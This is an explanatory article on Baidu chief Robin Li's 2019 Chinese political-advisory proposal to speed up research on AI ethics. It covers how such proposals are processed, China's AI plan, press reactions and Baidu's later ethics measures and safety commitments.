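# Robin Li's 2019 proposal to speed up research on AI ethics in China

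## Robin Li, the advisory body and China's AI policy before March 2019

Robin Li (Li Yanhong, born in 1968) is the co-founder and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine. In March 2019, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he asked the government to speed up research on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Members of that body can make suggestions but cannot pass laws. The government already had an AI plan that set dates for ethical rules.

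Li holds a Peking University degree in information management and a master's in computer science from the University at Buffalo. He worked on search engines in the United States before founding Baidu with Eric Xu in 2000. By 2019 the search business was dwindling and the company had turned to AI and self-driving cars, according to Caixin Global's *Home Appliance Manufacturer Calls for Rural Subsidies at 'Two Sessions'*. The state encouraged this shift. *Harness AI to help tackle tough issues, says Baidu's Li* (He, 2017) reports that in early 2017 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, named Baidu to lead the first national laboratory on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Self-driving technology was important to that project, according to China Daily (2020). South China Morning Post's *China's tech billionaires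 back ethical rules to guide development of AI* places Baidu in the first batch of "national AI champions", companies the government picked to lead the field. Li therefore advised the state on AI while running a company the state had chosen to help lead the field.

### The two bodies that meet in March

Each March two bodies hold concurrent meetings in Beijing, known as the Two Sessions. One is the National People's Congress, the legislature. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, its deputies review the central budget and the development plan, hear reports from the State Council (the cabinet) and the top judicial authorities, and since 2015 have also reviewed important legislation every year.

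The other body is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). Brookings' *At Chinese State of the Union, key technology policies underline innovation goals* (2015) explains that its members come from political parties and other organizations, and that some are independents. Yang (2019), writing for Caixin, described it as a forum where top business leaders, among others, give advice on possible new laws in their fields. Its chairman, Wang Yang, said in his May 2020 report that the CPPCC is neither an organ of power nor a legislature (reprinted for staff in Fujian University of Technology's *六月份教职工理论学习材料*, 2020).

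A provincial delegation or a group of at least 30 deputies can submit a motion to the National People's Congress, whose presidium decides whether to put it on the agenda. A CPPCC member can file only a proposal (提案), which needs no co-sponsors but leads to no vote and does not bind the government. Pekingnology's *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* (2021), a personal newsletter by an employee of the state news agency Xinhua, sets out these rules and adds that deputies to the legislature have a similarly limited option, the "suggestion". Deputies file far more suggestions than motions, as shown by the 2019 figures in the headline of Xinhua's *NPC Deputies File 491 Proposals, 8,000 Suggestions at Annual Legislative Session* (2019), where "proposals" means motions.

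### How a CPPCC proposal travels

A member, a group of members, a party or people's organization, or one of the CPPCC's own committees can submit a written proposal at any time and on any subject. A proposals committee then screens it. When the 2019 session closed, officials counted 5,113 proposals submitted and 3,859 formally filed, according to China Daily's *Economic, social concerns take center stage in National Committee* (2019). The CPPCC's report of May 2020 gave a final count of 5,488 submitted and 4,089 filed. On either count about three in four were filed, so formal filing is not much of a distinction. The share was higher a few years before, when the CPPCC judged 84% of 6,012 proposals useful enough to pass on, according to China Daily's *5,027 proposals passed up the line for review* (2016).

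The CPPCC next assigns each filed proposal to a body that has to deal with it. It divided the 4,089 proposals of 2019 among 175 such bodies, and most of the proposals went to central ministries. Dong (2020), in *国新办:防控疫情期间 代表委员提出400余件建议提案*, reported from a State Council briefing that ministries took the lead on 3,281 CPPCC proposals in 2019, or 85%. (The percentage fits the March count of 3,859, not the final one.)

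The responsible body must then reply to the member in writing. The national rules have provincial counterparts, and Guizhou CPPCC's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024) lists the steps as review, filing, handling and written answer. The body can reject the proposal. When CPPCC members proposed opening assisted reproduction to single women, the National Health Commission replied with a detailed case against egg freezing for them. The securities regulator agreed with a proposal on abusive deals between listed companies and their controlling shareholders, and promised to work with the legislature on the Company Law. Pekingnology translates both replies. Ministries publish many such replies online but sometimes omit the member's name, which makes it hard to match a proposal with its reply.

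For 2019, the CPPCC's leaders chose 40 topics as "key proposals", about one for every hundred proposals filed, and led visits and meetings to press for action on them. They also check on ministries more generally. China Daily's *AI proposal spotlighted in Zheng Jianbang's visit to MOST* (2020) covers one such visit, to the Ministry of Science and Technology, about an AI proposal that may not have been Li's.

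### What proposals achieve, and why executives file them

According to official figures, the responsible bodies finished handling all 4,089 proposals on time, but this measures only whether they replied. The State Council's figures come closer to measuring influence. In 2019, ministries adopted more than 3,000 suggestions and issued over 1,500 policy measures in response. The ministries produced these counts themselves, and the totals cover 7,162 suggestions from the legislature as well as the 3,281 CPPCC proposals. They also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because one proposal can contain several suggestions and one measure can respond to many proposals.

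In the CPPCC's May 2020 report on proposals, Zheng Jianbang told members that a suggestion the authorities cannot yet act on still counts as an achievement if it draws attention to the problem. Zheng also listed several dozen proposals from the 2019 session that had contributed to policy. They covered subjects from elderly care to the Yellow River, but not AI ethics.

Most academic work on CPPCC proposals concerns provincial and city committees. Chen and Zhao (2021), in *以协商实现治理*, studied proposals that the Shanghai CPPCC put on its website between 2012 and 2020. They found that proposals gather public opinion at the start of a policy, supply specific remedies during drafting, and open a channel for consultation during implementation. They also found that some kinds of proposer and some topics dominate, that quality does not keep pace with quantity, and that quality varies between policy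 fields. Shanghai's committee selected the proposals it published, so they are probably better than average, and the study is less useful for judging how often proposals influence policy than for understanding how they can.

Hainan province used to publish all its members' proposals with the government's answers, many of which were unfavourable. In one, the government said that private schools should train their own teachers. In another, it accepted that a rural road needed rebuilding but offered no money for it. At the national level, some proposals have clearly succeeded. He Dan, a CPPCC member, campaigned from 2017 for tax relief on childcare for children under three. The chairman praised the idea but asked what it would cost. He Dan and colleagues calculated that the cost would be minimal, and parents got the deduction after several rounds of review by the Ministry of Finance. This single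 case suggests that a narrow request with numbers attached has a better chance than a general appeal.

The head of a large company might submit a proposal for commercial reasons. A *New York Times* report in 2017 dismissed such proposals as "usually harmless suggestions about their pet causes". The newsletter Pekingnology disputes this, yet some of its examples come close to lobbying. The chairman of a pig-farming group, a deputy to the legislature, asked for special financing for major livestock companies and publicized the request in the media. It is unclear whether any conflict-of-interest rule applies to members of either body. The official view is that part-time members bring knowledge from their working lives, so a proposal close to a member's business is not in itself suspect. Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Titans Bring AI, 5G to the Table at 'Two Sessions'* (2019) says technology executives'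 past proposals reflected both their companies' positions and their wider visions for their industries.

Interviewed by Zhang (2017) in *2017年两会前瞻*, Li said that government departments answer proposals seriously, adopting some in part and explaining their position on others. He cited his 2016 proposal to open low-altitude airspace so that more flights would run on time, to which the civil aviation authority sent a long technical reply. He also regarded the deep-learning laboratory as a response to one of his earlier proposals, though commercial and public-spirited motives are hard to separate in that case.

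### Li's AI proposals from 2015 to 2018

That earlier proposal was the first in a series.

- 2015: Li proposed a national "China Brain" project to develop AI, as Meng (2015), in *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology*, reported. He had in mind a state-level effort comparable to the Apollo moon programme, and told reporters that the military was welcome to join, according to the South China Morning Post. A separate request that year would have let companies offer online hospital appointments.
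- 2016: Li took up self-driving cars or smart transport. The evidence is indirect: Huanqiu described his 2020 proposal as the fifth in a row to touch on these subjects, which puts the first in 2016.
- 2017: Li filed three proposals, all on AI. They covered face recognition to find missing children, traffic lights that adapt to live traffic, and a national action plan to spread AI through industry.
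- 2018: Li asked the government to support driverless cars in order to encourage industrial development.

In 2019 he added three more, on ethics, transport and electronic medical records.

Press reports differ on how many times Li had discussed AI at the Two Sessions. Caixin Global called 2019 the fourth time, while Sixth Tone and *春风徐徐脚步疾*, a Xinmin Evening News report (Jiang and Fang, 2019), called it the fifth year. Five is almost certainly right, since there is a proposal for each year from 2015 to 2019. Caixin Global named only the 2017 and 2018 proposals, so it is unclear which year it left out.

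Until 2019 the series promoted AI, often in areas where Baidu had something to offer, so the request on ethics that year was a change of subject for Li. For the traffic lights, he cited Baidu's experiments on roads near its offices, which had cut average waiting times. For missing children, he pointed to Baidu's software for matching a small child's photograph with one of the same child years later. He wanted the government to build a national database and connect face recognition to police and traffic cameras. Zhang, who set out this proposal in detail, mentioned no privacy safeguards. Li did raise one social harm in the same interview, saying that AI would eliminate some occupations, as steam and electricity had, and that government departments might need to prepare. But he made no proposal about it.

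### What the government had already planned

The Chinese government had already addressed AI ethics in July 2017, when the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan). DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) introduces the plan as a blueprint for "top-level design", the Chinese policy term for a framework that the central government draws up before officials write detailed rules. Each of the plan's three stages has an economic target and a target for ethical norms.

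| By | Ethics and law, in DigiChina's translation | Level of AI | Core AI industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | "initially establishing AI ethical norms, policies, and regulations in some areas" | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | "the initial establishment of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems" | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan |
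| 2030 | "more comprehensive AI laws and regulations, and an ethical norms and policy system" | World-leading overall, with China as the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The 2020 target is modest. It covers only "some areas", and the word "initially" means that a first draft could count. Unlike the economic targets, the ethics targets have no figures, so it would be hard to show that the government had missed them.

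A later chapter of the plan calls for research on the ethics of AI, an ethical framework for people and machines working together, and a code of conduct for designers of AI products. It also commits China to an active part in global AI governance. The chapter on supervision adds tougher penalties for data abuse, invasions of privacy and unethical conduct, along with self-discipline by companies. The State Council made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for moving the plan forward. Throughout the plan, ethical rules are meant to support the growth of AI as well as restrain it, and the heading over the relevant passage refers to norms "that promote the development of AI". In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed with an action plan for the AI industry for 2018 to 2020, which is available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*.

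Li asked for faster work on AI ethics about 20 months after the State Council had ordered such work, and 21 months before the plan's first deadline at the end of 2020. Ethical norms that appeared in 2019 or 2020 were due under the plan whether or not Li filed his proposal, so their appearance alone does not show that he influenced policy.

In December 2018 the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI released a first draft of ethical guidelines. It centred on "human-centric" AI, in which human values always come first. Under the draft, trustworthy AI had to comply with fundamental rights and applicable regulations, and respect core principles and values. When the Two Sessions opened three months later, others could already debate the EU's draft, and Li wanted China to take part in that international discussion.

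## What Li asked for in March 2019

On 3 March 2019, the day the CPPCC session opened, Li told reporters at the Great Hall of the People about a written proposal on AI ethics, one of three he had prepared. He argued for it again on 10 March in a speech to the CPPCC's full meeting. The text of the written proposal does not appear to be public, so its contents have to be taken from press summaries. The most detailed summary is by 中国电子报 (2019), an electronics industry newspaper, which printed it four days before the speech. China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019), the CPPCC's English account of the speech, is the fullest record of the request as a whole.

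科技日报 (2019), the science ministry's daily, gave the proposal's title as 加强人工智能伦理研究，打造智能社会发展基石 ("Strengthen research on AI ethics and lay the foundation for an intelligent society"). Both the summary and the speech close with the call to speed up that research. The two share much of their wording, so Li probably based the speech on the proposal. The speech has more detail on principles and products, though some of this may also have been in the written proposal.

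### The proposals on transport and medical records

Li's other two proposals were more concrete. On transport, he argued that spending on infrastructure could no longer relieve congestion by itself. According to Gasgoo's *Baidu’s Robin Li suggests at two sessions* (2019), he wanted sensors in a connected road network to let vehicles exchange information with each other and with the road, a computing platform to predict traffic jams from the combined data, and adaptive traffic lights and parking systems to help prevent them. He asked the government to speed up technical standards for linking vehicles with roads, and to try the lights and parking systems in a few cities before extending them nationwide.

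Baidu had a stake in this. Dou (2019) reports in *Baidu Plans to Run Commercial Self-Driving Pilots This Year, Robin Li Says* that the company was already controlling traffic lights in Beijing's Haidian district and the city of Baoding, and that Li expected the technology to cut waiting times by up to 40%. Li also said that people in Changsha would be able to hail driverless taxis that year. Fan (2019) adds in *Baidu chief calls for intelligent transportation solutions* that Baidu had obtained more than 50 licence plates for self-driving vehicles.

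The medical proposal dealt with two obstacles to using AI in health care. Doctors described the same condition in different ways, and researchers had no way to share patients' records while protecting privacy. Li wanted the National Health Commission to take charge of standards and data use. Companies, clinical research centres and professional bodies would then run trials on major diseases such as cancer, and local clinics would receive the technology once it had matured.

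In both proposals, Li wanted the people building AI systems to get more data. This matters for the ethics proposal because he cited the misuse of personal data as one of the dangers it should address.

### Li's reasoning

Li said that machines already came close to people at recognising speech and faces, and exceeded them in some respects. He expected them to replace people in driving, diagnosing illness, teaching and testing products. A machine would then be more than a tool, because it would help people make decisions or partly take over making them. This is the best part of his case, because a doctor who uses a tool answers for the diagnosis, but it is much less clear who answers for a diagnosis that a machine has made.

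He then discussed the public's worries about whether AI is safe and controllable, whether machines will replace people, and how to divide responsibility between people and machines. As an example of a privacy risk, he said that a company can combine a person's identity with data on their behaviour to provide a better service, but that improper use can expose that information. In the published accounts, Li cited no survey or incident as evidence for any of these worries.

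Caixin Global reported that Li also believed some fears about AI's harm to people came from misunderstandings, and that AI should assist people, not replace them. This is hard to reconcile with his own forecast about driving and diagnosis. He may have meant that machines would take over tasks without making people redundant, but he did not say so explicitly.

Finally, Li argued that China was a world leader in AI research and applications, but that its discussion of AI ethics had only just begun and had produced no broad consensus. In the written proposal, he added that China took little part in international work on the subject, and only at a shallow level. He told 科技日报 that China ranked first or second in the world in AI and had advantages in data, talent and funding, but was clearly weak in basic theory.

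Li acknowledged some earlier work on ethics. He cited the 2017 AI plan's target for 2020 and four principles that he credited to "some domestic enterprises". However, Federated Hermes, an investment manager, attributes the same principles to Li himself.

### The four requests

Li first asked government departments to lead research and top-level design on AI ethics, bringing together AI companies, industry users, the public and experts from several disciplines. Sixth Tone wrote that Li wanted the central government to "participate" in discussions, but the Chinese verb, 牵头, means to take the lead. The South China Morning Post listed "individual users", but the Chinese summary uses 行业用户, which suggests organisations that use AI in their own industries. Li mentioned ordinary people only as "the public" and did not say how the government should consult them.

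Li's second request was for ethical principles on security, privacy and fairness. He wanted them to serve people's wish for a better life while taking the industry's development into account, but did not say which should take priority if the two conflicted. He also wanted guidelines and said that "relevant issues should be evaluated", but did not say who should evaluate them or what should happen after a bad result. China's later system of ethics review, in which a committee can refuse a project, goes well beyond what he asked for.

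Huanqiu reported that Li made a more practical suggestion about privacy during the same Two Sessions. Organisations would let outsiders use their services through interfaces that hide the user data and source code. Society would first have to define who may obtain which information. These interfaces would not limit what data the companies themselves collect.

Li's third request was for leading AI companies to set an example in information recommendation (the automatic selection of news or videos for each user), self-driving vehicles and virtual reality. He wanted them to build ethical principles into product design and business operations so that the resulting services help people grow. He also wanted them to work on new ethical problems as they meet them and share what they learn. Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) describes this as strengthening the "responsibilities"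 of leading companies. The Chinese summary uses the word 担当, which is closer to a willingness to take on a duty than to legal liability.

Companies are worth involving because they know their products and can change them faster than a ministry can write rules. But Baidu was one of the leading companies, so Li was asking for his own firm to help write the principles and then show others how to follow them. In the published accounts, he did not ask for any outside check on how well Baidu did this.

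Li's fourth request was for China to take an active part in researching and writing global AI principles. He wanted it to help build an international consensus, identify areas that are off limits, and contribute ideas from traditional Chinese culture, such as putting people first.

### Forbidden research

The off-limits areas are the only part of the request that clearly implies stopping some work. The CPPCC's English account calls them "restricted areas", but the written proposal uses a stronger Chinese word, 禁区, which means "forbidden zone". Li wanted China to identify these zones early. According to Caixin Global, he thought certain areas of research should be forbidden because some groups had warned about the use of AI as a weapon.

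Caixin Global paraphrased Li rather than quoting him, and it is unclear whether he wanted to ban all research on AI weapons, only some of it, or other kinds of research as well. He also did not say who would impose a ban. Both the proposal and the speech put the forbidden zones under international principles, which suggests that he expected countries to settle them together. He asked China only to identify the zones, and a ban would need a further decision. Still, this was a change of emphasis for Li, who had said in 2015 that the military was welcome to join his "China Brain" project.

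### What Li did not ask for

In the summary of the proposal and the account of the speech, Li does not ask for a regulator, penalties, binding duties on companies or a timetable. He mentioned the 2020 target but did not ask the government to bring it forward or say what should be ready by then. Yang described all three of Li's proposals as being for future legislation, but the more detailed accounts do not support that description of the ethics proposal.

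General wording is common in CPPCC proposals, but Li's two others that year were more specific:

| Proposal | Who should lead | Rules requested | Practical steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical records | National Health Commission | Technical standards, laws and management rules for data | Selected trials, then use in local clinics |
| Transport | The state, with local authorities | Standards for linking vehicles and roads | Traffic lights and parking in selected cities, then nationwide |
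| AI ethics | Government departments, none named | Ethical principles and guidelines | Research, and companies setting an example |

Li was therefore willing to name a ministry and ask for faster legislation when he thought a subject needed it. His two more specific proposals would have helped companies use AI, whereas binding rules on ethics would have restricted them, including Baidu. This could explain why he asked for research on ethics rather than legislation, but it may also have been too early for a law. If China had no consensus on principles, as Li said, research was a sensible place to start, and legislation might have fixed the wrong rules in place.

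Others at the Two Sessions were already discussing legislation. The popular science newspaper 科普时报 (2019) reported that on 4 March Zhang Yesui, spokesman for the National People's Congress, said that the use of AI could bring new challenges to society and that China planned to pass laws regulating its development. Wang Xiaochuan, head of the search company Sogou and also a CPPCC member, asked for laws on personal information and data security to be passed faster. He also wanted more public data opened to AI companies, so his call for binding rules was compatible with a commercial interest in AI.

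Li went further in June 2023, when he called for "comprehensive legal frameworks" as well as ethical standards, and for more attention to preventing risks, according to China Daily (2023). But a month earlier he had said that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings, as China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) reported.

### Ethics and national advantage

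Li presented ethics as a way to get more out of AI. He told reporters that society could "gain more dividends from AI" only by studying ethics and properly handling the relationship between people and machines. In the speech, he said he wanted the research to help China "grasp the initiative" in a new technological revolution. He ended by urging faster work on ethics and innovation to "create China's competitive advantages in the industry".

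Li did not explain how ethics would produce an advantage. It might build trust, since people are more likely to ride in a driverless car if they believe it is safe. It might also bring influence over the rules, because a country that helps to write global principles can keep them compatible with its own companies' products. Li's complaint that China took little part in international work fits the second explanation better, though he may have had both in mind. He was not calling for a purely national race. According to Dai and Meng (2019), in *Baidu’s Robin Li shrugs off impact of US-China trade war*, he said on 3 March that China and the United States both had leading positions in AI, with some competition and "plenty of opportunities for collaboration".

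Li tied ethics to advantage, which probably made his request more attractive to a government that already treated AI as a national strategy. But he gave no general rule for choosing between the two when they conflict. He counted data among China's main strengths in AI, for example, and strict privacy rules would limit the data that companies could use. Bans on research raise the same problem, since they matter most where the research would be useful to whoever carried it out. Li's remark on weapons suggests that he accepted some limits of this kind.

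### The claim that AI will never dominate humans

Li also said people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because the technology had not reached that stage and never would, according to Zhang (2019), in *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions*. He had been more careful the year before. Chen (2018), in *Baidu's Robin Li*, quoted him as saying that a robot takeover was "not a problem at all" because researchers were still "quite far away" from artificial general intelligence, or machines that think like humans. Saying that AI will never reach that stage is a much stronger claim than saying it is far away, and the press reports include no argument for it.

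Li's prediction that AI would never surpass humans was already doubtful in 2019, since he said in his speech that machines exceeded people in some respects. By 2026 the strongest AI systems match or beat skilled specialists on many tasks in programming and mathematics, so the prediction holds only if "surpassing" means being better at nearly everything. AI does not dominate humans in 2026, but seven years is too short a time to show that it never will, and the growth in its abilities makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

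Li's claim that AI systems more capable than their makers will never dominate people narrowed what he was asking for. Someone who believes this has little reason to fund research on controlling such systems. Li listed "safe and controllable" among the public's worries, which could in principle cover that research, but his examples were products such as news feeds and self-driving cars. The one extreme danger he took seriously, AI weapons, comes from people misusing AI.

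Other Chinese work on AI ethics left the question open. In June 2019, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), the national expert committee on AI governance, called for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI. That November, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said that superintelligence was still far off, but that AI already surpassed humans in some fields and the range of those fields was growing fast. By July 2026, superintelligence was in the title of a Fudan University report on ethics by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence").

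## How the proposal was received and how Baidu acted on it

Press coverage of Li's proposal in March 2019 was mostly neutral, and outlets differed mainly in what they emphasised. Xinhua reported the speech as a call for government-led planning and drew attention to privacy leaks and the responsibilities of leading companies. China Daily gave more prominence to Li's assurance that AI would never dominate humans. The South China Morning Post treated the proposal as part of a wider push by technology executives, compared it with the EU's draft guidelines, and mentioned that Chinese companies were using face recognition to catch jaywalkers. The news site TechNode summarised that article and added that AI would keep spreading in China regardless of the public's concerns.

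Caixin and Sixth Tone paid more attention to Baidu's business. Yang wrote that technology leaders were promoting causes "near and dear to their hearts", and that Li saw AI as Baidu's future. Sixth Tone reported the proposal alongside Baidu's plan for driverless taxis in Changsha, which would let the company make money from its self-driving technology. Neither accused Li of bad faith. None of these outlets measured public opinion, so it is unknown whether many people in China noticed the proposal or what they thought of it.

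### Pony Ma's proposal

On the same day as Li, Ma Huateng, known as Pony Ma, made a separate proposal on technology ethics. Ma heads Tencent, the games and social media company that runs the messaging app WeChat. According to the South China Morning Post, he asked the government to step up ethical regulation of big data, AI and gene editing, and wrote that China's digital economy "cannot live without technology ethics". His proposal covered more technologies than Li's, which had asked for research and principles rather than regulation.

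Ma was also more specific about personal data. According to Caixin Global, he told reporters that companies should collect data only when necessary and should tell users how they keep and process it. He wanted guidance from regulators, because otherwise "the industry will be more chaotic". But he also saw a "contradiction" between protecting data and using it, and warned that too much protection would stop companies from targeting users precisely. Ma at least openly stated this conflict between privacy and business, which Li had left unresolved. Tencent had its own reasons to care about privacy, since critics had accused WeChat in early 2018 of snooping on private messages, which the company denied.

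Ma was a deputy to the National People's Congress, as Sixth Tone reports, though Caixin's reports mistakenly describe him as a member of the CPPCC. His document was therefore probably a deputy's "suggestion", which is no more binding than a CPPCC proposal.

In January 2019, before either man spoke, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up a committee to draft ethical guidelines, led by Chen Xiaoping, who developed the humanoid robot Jia Jia. Because Tencent and the association were also active on AI ethics, it is hard to credit later rules to Li in particular.

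### Official responses

A search for the proposal's Chinese title finds no written reply from a ministry. One may still exist, because published replies do not always name the member who made the proposal. Without such a reply, there is no direct evidence of which of Li's four requests, if any, the government accepted.

The CPPCC was favourable, at least to the extent of letting Li address its full meeting, which it could do for only a few of the thousands of proposals it received. It was already interested in AI. On 2 March its spokesman, Guo Weimin, said that the first of the current CPPCC's biweekly consultative meetings had focused on AI (Fan, 2019, *Highlights of the CPPCC National Committee news conference*). Guo wanted to bring AI further into the rest of the economy, and Fan's short account does not mention ethics.

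Zhang Yesui, the legislature's spokesman, gave details of its planned AI laws on 4 March, the day after Li spoke to reporters. The legislature's standing committee, which passes laws between the annual meetings, had put several relevant bills in its five-year plan, according to Global Times' *China speeds up legislation on AI*. These included laws on personal information and data security, and a revision of the law on scientific and technological progress. The personal information law was meant to fight the improper collection, abuse and leaking of such information, according to Xinhua's *China to legislate on personal information protection, AI* (2019).

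China Daily's *Highlights of news conference of NPC session* (2019) reports that the government promised to encourage AI through legislation while taking preventive steps to keep its use "safe and controllable". Li used the same phrase, but it is common in Chinese AI policy and is weak evidence of a connection to his proposal. The timing also counts against a connection, because Li had announced his proposal only a day earlier and the legislature did not write a five-year plan in response to it.

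Luo Jun, who heads a robotics industry alliance, welcomed the planned laws and told Global Times that they would help prevent abuse of the technology. A general AI law has taken much longer. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, was still promising to speed up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

### The 2018 privacy remark

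The clearest criticism in the press concerned Li's credibility. The South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics*, which first appeared on the technology site Abacus, reported that Li's proposal "did raise some eyebrows" because of his comments about privacy a year earlier. The article did not name anyone who objected.

Li had made the remark on 26 March 2018 at the China Development Forum in Beijing. Answering a question about data privacy, he said that Chinese people were "more open or less sensitive about the privacy issue" and that in many cases they would trade privacy for convenience, safety or efficiency. The South China Morning Post reported that he also acknowledged the country was becoming more aware of the problem. The remark was badly timed, because the press had just revealed how the data firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' information.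 *How much do Chinese people care about privacy?* (Yang, 2018) describes the heated debate that followed in China.

One user of the social network Weibo called the remark "shameless and underhanded", according to Sixth Tone's *Are Chinese People ‘Less Sensitive’ About Privacy?* (2018). Others replied that they were not willing to give up their data. The state broadcaster CGTN covered the backlash in *Permission denied?*, and the state-run China Daily's *Online trade of users' privacy for convenience too one-sided* (2018) carried a Beijing News comment that criticised Baidu for showing advertisements based on people's searches.

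Li also had defenders, including Wang Weilin, a Beijing resident with a degree in communications. Wang told Sixth Tone that people readily let Baidu's map app see their location and give shops their contact details in exchange for coupons. He thought that Li, as an industry insider, had the data to know this. Some of Li's critics answered that users had no real choice. Wang's examples don't settle this, because a map app needs its user's location, and the user may still object to what the company later does with it.

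Feng Chucheng of the risk analysis firm Blackpeak said that Baidu "should be leading the charge to improve privacy rights" instead of describing how weak they were. A year later, Li said that ethical principles should cover privacy and asked leading companies to set an example, which is close to what Feng wanted. The backlash may have influenced him, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

No scholar appears to have published on Li's motives for the 2019 proposal, so the reasons to doubt his sincerity are the 2018 remark and Baidu's commercial interests. Baidu's later conduct is better evidence of whether he was sincere, because Li had asked companies like his to lead by example.

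### Baidu's principles and memberships

The four principles that Li's speech credited to "some domestic enterprises" appear as his own in Baidu's 2020 report on environmental, social and governance matters, according to the case study Federated Hermes' *Baidu* (2025):

- AI should be safe and controllable, which is the highest principle.
- It should give people more equal access to technology and abilities.
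- It should help people learn and grow, and should not surpass or replace them.
- It should bring people more freedom and possibilities.

Li was therefore probably citing his own principles to the CPPCC without saying they were his, which made industry support for them look broader than it may have been. He repeated them in Baidu's 2022 report, according to a company press release reprinted by MarTech Series as *Baidu’s 2022 ESG Report Highlights “Safe and Controllable” as Highest Principle*. The principles are too general for an engineer to use in deciding when to stop a project. The third is also hard to reconcile with driverless taxis, which replace the driver.

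On 16 October 2018, before Li made his proposal, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a US-led group of companies and civil society organisations that studies good practice in AI (Partnership on AI, 2018). Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought". The company's AI leaders were to join working groups on subjects such as safety and fairness.

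Baidu left the Partnership in 2020, though Federated Hermes reports that it "reaffirmed its active participation" that year, presumably before leaving. According to IndiaAI, Baidu cited financial constraints but said it was discussing a renewal of its membership. This explanation is not very convincing, since Baidu spent 5.7 billion yuan on research and development in the last quarter of that year. Worsening relations between China and the United States may have mattered more, though Baidu did not say so. It is unclear whether the company rejoined. Li had complained in 2019 that China took little part in international work on AI ethics, and Baidu's departure left the Partnership without a Chinese member.

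At home, Baidu belonged to an industry league that helped issue the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, eleven weeks after Li's speech, according to CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019). The other issuers were research institutes and universities, so Baidu's own contribution is hard to judge. Baidu was also one of 29 vice-chairs of the council of China's AI Industry Alliance, which drafted a self-discipline pledge that year. DigiChina noted that it was unclear whether all members would sign.

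### The ethics committee and safety commitments

Baidu set up a technology ethics committee in October 2023. The company said in its third-quarter earnings report that the committee would "guide the practices of technology professionals", according to the South China Morning Post article *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee*. In August 2024, Baidu published its "AI Ethics Measures", which build on Li's four principles and provide for staff training, work on industry standards and oversight by the committee.

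Federated Hermes had been asking for published principles since 2019, when its staff raised ethical concerns at a trial of self-driving cars at Baidu's headquarters. Baidu answered a letter in 2020 with details of how it blocked harmful content and reduced bias in its algorithms. Federated Hermes then asked repeatedly for a meeting, and got one in 2024. As an investor, it has an incentive to present its lobbying as a success, but by its own account it was still suggesting at that meeting that Baidu describe "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI that carry unacceptable risk. Baidu's measures apparently contained no such areas, although Li had asked China in 2019 to identify forbidden zones.

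The committee does not appear to have published any project decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever refused or changed a project. Having a committee is also no longer a sign of leadership. In April 2026 ten government departments issued measures that require companies to set up AI ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

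Baidu made its most detailed promises in December 2024, when it and 16 other companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories agreed to set up teams to assess risk and to have specialists try to make their models misbehave before release. They also promised to protect user data, tell the public about their models' limits and study dangers from new systems such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the commitments very similar to international ones.

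The commitments are voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that they have no binding enforcement, but that a government think tank asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and tests by 15 March 2025. This request makes the commitments more serious than a simple declaration. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models, but neither Baidu nor any other Chinese company is among them. Baidu may test for such risks without publishing a policy, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's own account.

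Baidu offers the most evidence of what it has done in self-driving cars. It published a safety report on its Apollo driving system in July 2018, before Li's proposal. In an undated presentation, Baidu describes backup systems and more than 40 sensors on each car, and claims a tenfold advantage over human drivers on major accidents and insurance claims after 170 million kilometres of operation. Such an advantage would matter a great deal for safety if it held up, but the figures are the company's own, and comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on which roads and accidents they include. Baidu also says it has helped prepare nearly 100 standards on AI safety and ethics, but this work does not show how its products behave. Its published statements on ethics give no comparable figures for information recommendation or virtual reality, the other two areas in which Li wanted companies to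 set an example.

### Li's positions after 2019

Li's later proposals returned to promoting AI. In 2021 he planned five proposals, three of them on AI, according to China Daily's *Baidu's Li makes a case for using emerging tech to sustain innovation* (2021). He asked for faster commercial use of self-driving cars, for smart speakers and other devices in elderly care, and for more training of AI specialists. He also wanted data to flow freely between internet platforms under stronger rules on sharing, which was the closest he came to the concerns of his 2019 proposal.

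In 2022 Li asked the government to let self-driving cars operate without safety drivers and to speed up revision of the road traffic law. China Daily's *Baidu head stresses innovation in autonomous driving policies* (2022) reported his argument that the country with the more innovative policies would "gain an upper hand in international competition". He had presented ethics as a source of national advantage in 2019, and now sought that advantage by removing legal obstacles. But he also asked for rules on insurance and accidents, which are more practical than anything in the ethics proposal. They would help settle who is responsible when a machine is driving, one of the questions he had raised in 2019.

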